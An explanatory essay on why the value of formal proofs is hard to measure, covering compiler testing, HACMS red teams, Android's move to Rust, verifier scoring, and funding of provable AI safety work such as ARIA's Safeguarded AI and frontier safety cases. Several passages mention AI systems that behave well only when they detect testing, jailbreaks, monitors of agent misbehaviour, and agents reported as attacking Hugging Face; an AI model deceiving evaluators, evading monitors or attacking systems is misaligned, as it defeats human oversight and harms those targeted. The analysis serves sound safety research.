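Researchers can try to break a verified program rather than wait for it to fail, and try just as hard to break similar programs without proofs to estimate the baseline rate of bugs. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr did this for compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

The tool Csmith writes random C programs whose meaning the C standard fully determines. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, it was probably wrong, so the developers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and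 silently mistranslated others.

Csmith found errors in early versions of CompCert, but all of them were outside what its proof covered. Some were in the part that reads C source code, which had no proof at the time. Others arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it. The researchers found bugs in the optimising middle part of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's.

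This is some of the best evidence that a proof has prevented bugs. The researchers had no stake in CompCert, and they recorded how hard they looked, which people who count vulnerabilities almost never do. If mistranslations had turned up at a steady rate of one per two years of processor time, the chance of finding none in six years would have been only 5%. The results for the other compilers show that an ordinary team writing an optimising compiler makes many such mistakes.

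But the comparison has limits. CompCert performed fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it had fewer opportunities to go wrong. Csmith's programs also left out parts of C, including recursion and floating-point numbers, so the search could not reveal errors in how the compilers handled them. And a count of mistranslations does not measure harm, since many of the bugs in the other compilers might never have affected a real program.

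### Hiring attackers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid people to attack verified systems in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran for several years from 2012. A red team, made up of security experts acting as attackers, first took control of an ordinary small quadcopter with ease. Researchers then rebuilt its software using formal methods and programming languages that rule out common memory errors. The red team attacked the new version and couldn't take it over.

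The programme repeated the exercise with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer ran on seL4, which has been proved to keep programs separated as its configuration requires. According to Kevin Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), the red team had six weeks and more access to the helicopter's computers than a real attacker could expect. The team started with control of a camera's software. It could disrupt that software but could not break out to reach the functions that mattered for flight.

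An attack of this kind is more informative than a quiet period of the same length. Suppose a manager thinks a system is equally likely to be secure or to have a serious weakness, and that a good red team would find such a weakness 90% of the time. If the team finds nothing, her confidence that the system is secure should rise from 50% to 91%. In the earlier example of a component with one failure every two years, a whole quiet year raised confidence only to 62%.

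The 90% is hard to establish because it depends on the attackers' skill, time and access, and the quadcopter trial provides only a little evidence about it. An attacker with a year and a larger budget might succeed where this team failed, or might avoid the protected software, for example by jamming the helicopter's radio. The trials also can't show how much of the improvement came from seL4's proof, because the researchers changed the programming languages, the division of the system into parts and much of the code at the same time. Testing a version with the same structure and an unverified kernel would have helped to separate these effects, but the published accounts describe no such trial.

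### Pooling many components

Rare failures are much easier to count across many components. Suppose a component without a proof would have 0.5 serious failures a year. As calculated earlier, it would have to run for six years before the chance of a failure-free record fell to 5%. Two hundred such components would have 100 failures a year in total. The chance that all of them run for t years without a failure is e<sup>−100t</sup>, which falls to 5% after 0.03 years, or about 11 days.

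Pooling also makes partial success visible. If proofs prevented 80% of the failures, the yearly total would fall from about 100 to about 20. Chance typically moves a total of 100 by about 10 either way, so a drop of 80 would be too large to attribute to luck. With the same improvement, a single component would go from one failure every two years to one every ten, and its owner could easily miss the change.

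The calculation assumes that the components fail independently. If all 200 use the same library, one fault in it may cause 200 failures in a day and none for the next decade, and the pool will provide little more evidence than a single component. The analyst also needs to know the earlier failure rate and be sure that nothing else changed. Healy and Malhotra's study of disaster spending used the same method, with counties in place of components.

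### Android's change of language

Google has applied this approach to Android, its operating system for phones, on a larger scale than any verification project. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which competes directly with C and C++. Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks its rules for using pointers, and it adds checks on array positions at run time. A Rust version of `before` could contain the same mistake, but it would stop with an error when x came first instead of reading outside the array. The compiler is a verifier in this limited sense, and every Rust programmer uses it, often without thinking of it as one.

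| Year | Share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory safety | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not stated |

The shares for 2019 and 2024 and the projection come from Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025). The latest share comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) and is based on nearly complete data for the year.

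Unlike a count, a share isn't inflated when people search harder and find proportionally more vulnerabilities of every kind. In 2023, for instance, Android received unusually many reports, and the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities rose slightly while their share continued to fall.

However, the share can also fall because other kinds of vulnerability increase. In 2019, the 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities were 76% of a total of about 293, so about 70 had other causes. In 2024, the 36 memory-safety vulnerabilities were 24% of a total of 150, so about 114 had other causes. Had the others stayed at 70, memory safety would have accounted for 34% of the 2024 total instead of 24%. Some of the fall in the share therefore comes from growth in other vulnerabilities, but most of it comes from the drop of more than 80% in the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities.

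### How much of the fall Rust explains

The fall has several causes. Google explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that the density of vulnerabilities in code of age t falls roughly as e<sup>−t/λ</sup>, where λ is the average time a vulnerability survives. With the 2.5 years that Google uses for Android, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e<sup>2</sup>) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer survival times from an academic study, the factor is 3.4. Rescorla could not find this depletion, but Ozment and Schechter found it in OpenBSD, where it was slower.

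A company that stops adding unsafe code will therefore have fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities over time, even if it leaves the old code mostly alone. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years while its new code gradually moves to safe languages over ten years. The number of vulnerabilities dropped sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown. Android did better than the simulation, and Google suggests this may be because of its other efforts to protect the unsafe code. Without a version of Android that stayed with C++ for comparison, we can't tell from the total decline how much came from the switch to safe languages and how much from those other efforts.

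Comparing Rust code with C and C++ code gives a more direct answer. By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 for C and C++. Vander Stoep describes this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction. The figures imply a 5,000-fold reduction, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the upper end is roughly 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

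People have had decades to search the older code and only a few years to search the Rust, but the difference is too large for this to explain much of it. In December 2022, Google (2022) reported that nobody had discovered a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 1.5 million lines of Rust. At the density of C and C++, that much code would contain about 1,500. If people had discovered only 1% of these by then, the expected number of reports would have been 15, and the chance of seeing none would have been about three in ten million.

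The comparison assumes that people have searched the Rust code fairly seriously for bugs, and that the new components are similar to those in C++. Google wrote in 2022 that it would otherwise have written the Rust components in C++, which supports the second assumption. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. The one potential vulnerability arose in this unsafe code. Google gave it a CVE number to make sure that the fix received priority, so it appears in the usual count of vulnerabilities even though Google fixed it before any public release.

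Rust also brought Android's managers benefits they could see sooner. Vander Stoep compares changes of similar size by the team's developers, many of whom use both Rust and C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers were not assigned a language at random, so the easier tasks may have gone to Rust. Still, a manager could have supported the switch on these figures alone, without considering security.

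### Android's figures in 2026

A single month's patch count is a poor guide to the trend. Android's October 2026 update patched 25 vulnerabilities (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and the next one fixed 216 (Cybernews, *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk*, 2026). This increase does not mean that Android became almost nine times less safe in a month.

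The worst of the 216 was a memory-safety error that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. It was in a C++ file with a copyright date of 2017, although nobody has established when the error entered the file. Writing new code in Rust doesn't remove an error like this, which remains until somebody finds and fixes it or replaces the file. Old code may have fewer vulnerabilities per line, but a single one can still be very serious.

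Searches by AI systems will also make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. If AI systems are especially good at finding memory-safety errors in old C++ code, Android's share could rise again while its code continues to improve. Google could reduce this problem by reporting vulnerabilities by the date the faulty code was written, as Ozment and Schechter did, along with a measure of search effort.

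### Points for a correct proof

In research, a scoring system can simply award credit for proofs, which a count of warnings per minute does not. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers that Infer once entered, works this way. Its organisers give each tool a large set of programs with properties to check, and they know in advance which programs satisfy them. The standard scores are:

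| Tool's answer | Program satisfies the property | Program violates it |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | +2 | −32 |
| "Violated" | −16 | +1 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A correct proof scores 2 points and a correct alarm scores 1, while a wrong proof loses 32 and a false alarm loses 16. If a tool's maker has confidence q in a verdict, answering "satisfied" scores 2q − 32(1 − q) points on average, and answering "violated" scores q − 16(1 − q). Both averages are positive only if q is above about 94%, so below that level a tool scores better by giving no verdict than by guessing.

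This makes a verifier's successes as easy to count as a bug finder's. But it works because the organisers already know the right answers, whereas a company checking its own new software doesn't. The score also treats all programs within a category as equally important, so a proof about a toy example can earn as much as one about a device driver. The organisers also chose to make a proof worth two alarms, a ratio that no data on losses imply. A company that copied it for bonuses would be guessing at the value of proof, though perhaps more accurately than if it gave proof no value.

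### Certificates that others can check

Verifiers contain bugs too, so SV-COMP also asks tools for evidence that other programs can check. For an alarm, the evidence describes a path to the error, and for a proof, it usually consists of invariants that make the argument easier to repeat. A proof certificate records more, enough for a separate checker to confirm every step of the argument. The checker can be much smaller and simpler than the tool that found the proof.

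SAT solvers, the programs on which CBMC relies, often produce such certificates when they report that no values make a formula true. Without a certificate, the user would have to trust a complicated program. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about whole numbers with a proof of about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read but which a computer can check.

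A seller can deliver a certificate to the customer. The customer can have someone else check it, refuse software without one, and count how many of its components have one. George Necula and Peter Lee showed in 1996 that a certificate can also make programs run faster. In their scheme, an operating system accepted small programs from outsiders if each came with a proof that it would not misuse memory. After checking the proof once, the system could run the program without repeated safety checks.

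In one of the failures that Fonseca and colleagues found, IronFleet's build tool overlooked a crash in the prover and reported success. A separate certificate checker would have detected the failure, because a crashed prover produces no valid certificate. But checking a certificate cannot detect a wrong specification. In the secunet project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys, and a checker would still have confirmed every proof.

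Counting certificates could also distort people's work, as counting bugs does. An engineer who needs more certificates can split one function into five and prove trivial facts about each. Brahmi and colleagues sometimes observed "excessive splitting" at Airbus, though they don't suggest that anyone did it to improve the figures. A customer would do better to ask what share of its most dangerous failures the certified properties rule out. This is the share c in the formula for a proof's benefit, and no checker can calculate it.

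### A probability that no fault exists

Safety engineers need a way to combine a proof with evidence from tests. One approach is to put a number on the proof itself. If a program has a 1% chance of containing any fault, and a faulty version would fail on one demand in a thousand, the chance that it fails on a given demand is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. To support that figure by testing alone, at the usual 95% confidence, one would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure. About 3,000 are enough to support the figure of one in a thousand, so in this example the proof does the work of the other 297,000 tests.

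Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed this idea in 2012 for systems with two channels, such as two separate programs that can each shut down a reactor. Suppose channel A is complicated and fails on one demand in a thousand. Channel B is simple enough to verify, and has a 1% chance of containing a fault. The system fails only if both channels do. Even if a faulty B failed every time A did, the probability of the system failing on a given demand would be at most 0.001 × 0.01, which is again one in 100,000.

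Two failure rates can't be multiplied in this way, because the same difficult inputs may cause both programs to fail, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by multiplying A's failure rate by the chance that B contains a fault, which doesn't depend on the next demand. But both numbers may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that both teams worked from the same mistaken requirements, so that both channels fail whenever they are needed. The chance of failure is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than the product of the two numbers.

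Tests can support the assessor's figure of 0.01 only if faults cause failures often enough to show up in testing. If a faulty version would fail on one demand in a thousand, 3,000 successful tests reduce the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.05%. If it would fail on one in a million, the same tests reduce the chance only to 0.997%. The faults that remain after a proof are likely to include some that cause failures this rarely. An assessor can also cite the quality of the specification, the tools and the people, but there is no accepted rule for converting these into a probability. If she should have said 0.1 instead of 0.01, the final figure is ten times too optimistic, and people may not question it because it looks precise.

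A track record would give the number a firmer basis. Somebody would have to register each proof on completion, with its claims and assumptions, and record every violation of a proved property found later. If people found 10 violations across 1,000 comparable proofs, 0.01 would be a reasonable starting point for the next one. That figure would still be too low if some violations had gone unnoticed, so the register would be most useful if people also searched a sample of the verified programs for bugs, as Yang and his colleagues did with CompCert, and recorded how long they had searched.

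## How the same bias would affect judgments of provable AI safety research

Provable AI safety research seeks mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems. It competes for money and attention with testing, which produces lists of faults. If companies have undervalued proofs about software because they could not count the benefit, people who fund AI safety research might make the same mistake. This mistake and the distortions described below are possible errors, inferred from the history of software tools. How often funders make them is a separate question.

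### A guarantee for an AI system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

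Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a power grid. The world model might consist of equations for the flow of power, along with possible levels of demand and rates at which lines fail. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in any year to stay below a limit ε. Engineers rarely know exactly which model is right, so they may use a set W of models. The verifier then has to show that

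P(blackout in model w) ≤ ε for every w in W.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees weaker than certainty. The verifier may prove that a violation never occurs, give a reliable upper limit on its probability, or, failing both, estimate that limit, as long as the estimate converges with more computation. But they demand a lot of the world model, which should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

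Proponents of provable AI safety doubt that tests alone can justify high confidence. Red-teaming turns up examples of bad behaviour that the developer can fix, but the testers may miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

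In another passage, the paper treats tests as stronger evidence. It suggests that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failing, by the formula for a quiet year. Ruling out that rate at the usual 95% level takes about three million failure-free miles. The paper notes that even then, the result may stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

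### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of the framework paper, originally directed it. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave the programme's aim as developing the safety standards needed for transformational AI. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

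By April 2025 the programme had chosen nine teams to work on quantitative guarantees for AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning, but it cancelled the award in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the required abilities anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant.

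ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives the speed of AI progress as the reason, and adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely.

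The programme now has two parts. One builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The other applies such methods, chiefly to security. ARIA is backing eight security projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It invites further proposals on a rolling basis, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. The programme ends in late 2027.

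Most of this work uses AI to prove things about software, whereas the 2024 framework was meant to prove things about how AI systems affect the world. The two overlap when an AI agent runs inside a boundary that engineers have verified, because the proof shows that the boundary limits what the agent can reach, however it behaves.

Ammann, the programme's director, defines success in a narrow sense as "credible proof points" within the programme's lifetime. She describes the verified components as its most measurable impact, but expects the most consequential applications to come later, from other people using the tools. An assessor in 2027 will therefore be able to examine the part of the programme that she considers less important.

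ARIA's call for security projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), has more detailed criteria, including the precision and completeness of the specification, the realism of the assumed threats, performance against independent attackers, and the likelihood that somebody will adopt the result. The criteria don't include the number of theorems or the number of bugs.

### The tallies on the other side

People who look for faults in AI systems, or use AI systems to look for faults in software, have much more to report at any time. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, and anyone can see from the model's answer that it worked. A red team can list its successful attacks. ARIA itself begins its case for proof with a tally of bugs, including 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

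Jailbreak counts have the same weaknesses as CVE counts. For example, fifty wordings of one trick could count as fifty jailbreaks or as one. But a funder who has to write a report this year can still include these counts.

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a SoTA Letters piece inviting applications, Ammann supports using AI to find and patch bugs. But she objects that this leaves attackers and defenders in a continuing contest, because attackers get the same tools, defenders need time to install each fix, and a patch closes only one hole. She compares the alternative, proving that bugs are gone, to the work on the millennium bug, which threatened computers at the start of 2000. People remember it as a disaster that never happened, and she asks applicants to make AI-driven attacks a "non-event" too.

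The Y2K comparison also shows why preventive work is hard to credit, since New Year's Day 2000 would have been just as uneventful if most of the faults had been harmless. A funder who gives proofs no credit for an uneventful 2028 may cancel work that was worth far more than its cost.

Estimating the baseline rate will often be harder for AI than for ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could see that improvement because they had many bridges to count. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by highly capable AI systems.

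A period without incidents is also weaker evidence if the system can tell when people are watching. A system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise could have a perfect record for years, whether or not its safety guarantee is sound. This weakens the evidence from red-teaming too, so it isn't a reason to prefer either red-teaming or provable safety research over the other.

### Drifting towards visible results

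A team trying to prove that an AI controller keeps a power grid stable might find a pattern of demand that makes the controller fail. This discovery is useful, and it makes a better progress report than "we have completed four of the nine lemmas". If the funder responds with praise and money, the team has a reason to look for more failures and put off the proof. Infer's developers moved a long way from proof toward finding bugs, while still using the mathematics of verification.

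ARIA's change of direction may look like an example of this bias, because the speed of visible results influenced the choice. When an interviewer asked Dalrymple why the new applications seemed most useful, part of his answer was that "feedback loops in information technology are much faster".

The choice was not necessarily a mistake. Dalrymple wanted faster feedback because he expected AI to change society sooner, which would leave less time for slow projects to help. He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems doing research. The programme still requires proofs, and it moved to a field where outside attackers can test them. A funder with no bias towards countable results could have made the same decision for these reasons.

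If the programme produces a verified firewall that nobody can break, people may take it as strong evidence for the whole 2024 framework because it is the most visible part. The firewall would show that AI can help to verify important software, but very little about whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a power grid, let alone for a society. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critical talk, broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this is a substitute for working on AI safety.

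### Paying for theorems

A funder who notices that proofs get too little credit might try to correct this by counting theorems, which is easy to do. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which standard AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Such counts are a good way to track how well models write verified code, but they are of little use for measuring safety, because every specification counts the same whether or not a violation would hurt anyone.

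A team might prove that an AI agent's program never writes outside its own folder. The statement is precise, and the proof may be routine. Or the team could try to prove that the agent never takes an action that causes someone harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "causes" is easy to define formally, although theorists have proposed definitions of both. While one team worked to agree on such a definition, another could prove a hundred properties like the one about folders. Paying per theorem would reward the second team, much as a bonus for bug counts draws effort away from proof in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

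ARIA's rules offer some protection against this. The security call excludes projects whose claims are vague or inflated, or whose defensive value is marginal. It also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can look for what a theorem leaves out. Ammann expects such checking to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because people will then have to trust the specifications and assumptions. But somebody still has to judge whether a specification matters, which can't be done by counting theorems.

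### Guarantees that cover too little

The lack of a count of prevented failures can also protect bad work. A researcher whose guarantee covers nothing important can explain the absence of visible results in the same way as one whose guarantee has prevented a disaster. A funder who has learned that prevention is hard to see may be too willing to believe both.

A small calculation shows how an impressive guarantee can be nearly empty. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most ε in every world model it considers. Let δ be the chance that the real world differs from all of those models in some way that matters. Even if a violation were certain in that case, the overall chance of one would be at most

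ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 5%, this limit is just over 5%, and making ε a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. The theorem gives ε, but someone has to estimate δ by judging the models.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), gives reasons to think that δ will stay large for the threats people worry about most. He points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not directly to the world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software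 would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Biological threats are much harder to model. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and when scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

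A commenter on Dickson's post calls it a reasonable, if uncharitable, response to the most extreme claims for provable safety, made by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. But the commenter objects that Dickson treats the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same. The commenter says the actual proposal on DNA was to check narrower questions, such as whether someone is using a synthesis machine to produce something harmful. Building a machine that provably will not make certain known pathogens does not require simulating the human body.

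Dickson also says the advocates mostly hope for failure rates of effectively zero. This does not fit the 2024 definition, which accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. He would probably call such a limit an estimate unless someone could justify the world model behind it, and citing the definition does not answer that part of his objection.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes a small demonstration in which an automated method extracted ordinary Python code from an AI system trained to add numbers. Dafny then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker concludes that proof is not impossible here, and proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as the law bans drugs that lack them. But everyone agrees on what addition means, so the example avoids the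 hardest part of the problem. The comparison with drugs also supports proof less than it seems to, because drug companies get their safety figures largely from trials.

Dickson argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be extremely valuable, so we should already have several if such proofs were remotely practical. The measurement asymmetry weakens this argument a little, since buyers may refuse a worthwhile proof when they can't see its benefit. It doesn't weaken it much for drones, because their owners notice crashes. Proponents can accept that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles and still expect AI to remove them. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2024. But better proofs don't provide the missing measurements of cells and brains, and Dickson expected AI to obtain those too late to help.

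Much of this disagreement is about coverage, the share c of the danger that a theorem rules out. A proof about a list of known pathogens is far more feasible than a proof about every harmful sequence, but it doesn't cover new viruses. Each time proponents answer an objection by narrowing the specification, they make the guarantee easier to believe but reduce its coverage. The narrower guarantee may still be well worth having, but that depends on numbers neither side has supplied.

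### An invented funding decision

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. The first is a red-teaming exercise that will find 40 faults, 10% of which would each cause a loss of £0.1 million if nobody fixed them. The second is a proof that addresses a 30% risk of losing £10 million and rules out 60% of the causes of that loss.

| Project | Calculation | Expected loss avoided |
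|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 40 × 10% × £0.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Proof with 60% coverage | 30% × £10 million × 60% | £1.8 million |
| Proof with 10% coverage | 30% × £10 million × 10% | £0.3 million |

The proof is worth more than four times as much as the red-teaming at 60% coverage, but less at 10%. The two projects are worth the same when 3c = 0.4, or at about 13% coverage. The funder won't find the actual coverage in the red team's list of faults, which is the same in every case, or in the theorem, which shows what is ruled out but not how much of the danger that represents.

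Waiting to see whether the large loss happens will not help her much in judging the level of coverage. With 60% coverage, the risk of the loss falls from 30% to 12%, so there is an 88% chance that it never happens. With 10% coverage, the risk falls only to 27%, so the chance is 73%. If she first thought the two levels equally likely, seeing no loss should raise her confidence in the higher one only from 50% to 55%.

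The value of the red-teaming is uncertain too. If half of the faults would have caused losses, fixing them would save £2 million, which is more than the proof saves even with 60% coverage. One of the faults might also contribute to the large risk. If fixing it lowered that risk from 30% to 25%, the repair would save £0.5 million, more than the table gives for fixing all 40 faults. A count of faults can therefore undervalue bug finding as well as proof.

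Estimates of coverage exist in some fields. The Mars analysis implies that a perfect proof about software would have covered about 20% of the risk. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other kinds of deception or compromised suppliers. Proofs about code can't be expected to prevent much of the rest. Both figures are upper limits, because a real proof covers only some of the software and some of the ways it can fail. Still, the funder would learn more from a figure like this than from either project's output.

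### Safety cases

AI developers already make claims about things that will not happen. Such a claim can take the form of a safety case, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each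 new level of capability brings its own complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, lists safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines apply to training, not to a model's later use. They recommend attacking the company's own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) and monitoring agents with high recall. Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches. It can't be measured by counting alerts, since missed actions produce none. A developer could plant 100 harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, much as some of Coverity's customers planted bugs. This test would overestimate recall if a model's real misbehaviour were harder to recognise than the planted actions.

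A safety case therefore has the same problem as a proof, because a company whose training run finishes without an incident may only have been lucky. This problem also affects developers who have no interest in formal methods, so they would benefit from better ways of judging claims of absence.

A safety case also makes the choice between proof and testing less stark, because a proof can support one step of the argument while tests support others. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for a safety case with quantifiable guarantees, and they accept empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. The developer then has to explain what the proof contributes and which dangers it leaves to the remaining steps, information that a theorem alone omits.

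### What a funder should ask for in advance

The funder in the example needed to know the size of the loss, its probability and the share of its causes that the work would address. She should ask for these before the project starts, because afterwards the applicants will be tempted to choose whichever measure makes them look best, and she may be tempted to accept it. Red-teaming applicants should have to answer equivalent questions, or the comparison will favour them.

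| Subject | Question for a proof project | Question for a red-teaming project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Which event would the proof help to prevent, and what would it cost? | What would each kind of fault cost if nobody fixed it? |
| Baseline | How likely is the event without the proof? | What share of the faults would ever cause harm? |
| Coverage | Which causes does the specification leave out, and how could the world model be wrong? | Which kinds of fault will the team not look for? |
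| Test | Who will attack the result, and for how long? | How many planted faults does the team find? |

The applicants should give their answers on coverage as ranges, and someone else should check them. If the whole range lies above the break-even point of 13%, she should fund the proof. If it lies below, she should fund the red team. If the range includes 13%, she could pay for a study of coverage first, but the study may not be worth much. Suppose coverage is equally likely to be 60% or 10%. Funding the proof now saves £1.05 million on average. A perfect study would raise that average to £1.1 million by letting her switch to red-teaming when coverage is low, so she should pay at most £50,000 for the study.

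She should also ask how likely the proposed test is to find a serious weakness. ARIA divides its security projects into eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attack and one for review. The attackers can watch the work throughout, which should help, but they have to cover several teams at once. If they would find a serious weakness that exists 30% of the time, an unsuccessful attack should raise confidence in a component from 50% to only 59%, compared with 91% for the very good red team in the earlier example. ARIA asks the attackers to report all their attempts, not just their successes, so a reader can see how hard they tried. A reader would learn more if the attackers were given an unverified version of the same component to attack.

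Long projects need intermediate results that do not encourage the team to count bugs. ARIA favours targets that a team can approach in stages, each with some value of its own. At each stage, the funder could ask the team which causes of the loss it has ruled out and which remain. The team would still be welcome to report counterexamples, but finding none would not count against it.

Finally, she should decide who will monitor the guarantees after the funding ends. ARIA's programme will be over by the end of 2027, and a guarantee against a rare loss may not be tested in practice until many years later. Somebody has to keep a register of the kind proposed earlier for proofs and check whether the assumptions still hold, with a budget that does not depend on finding anything.
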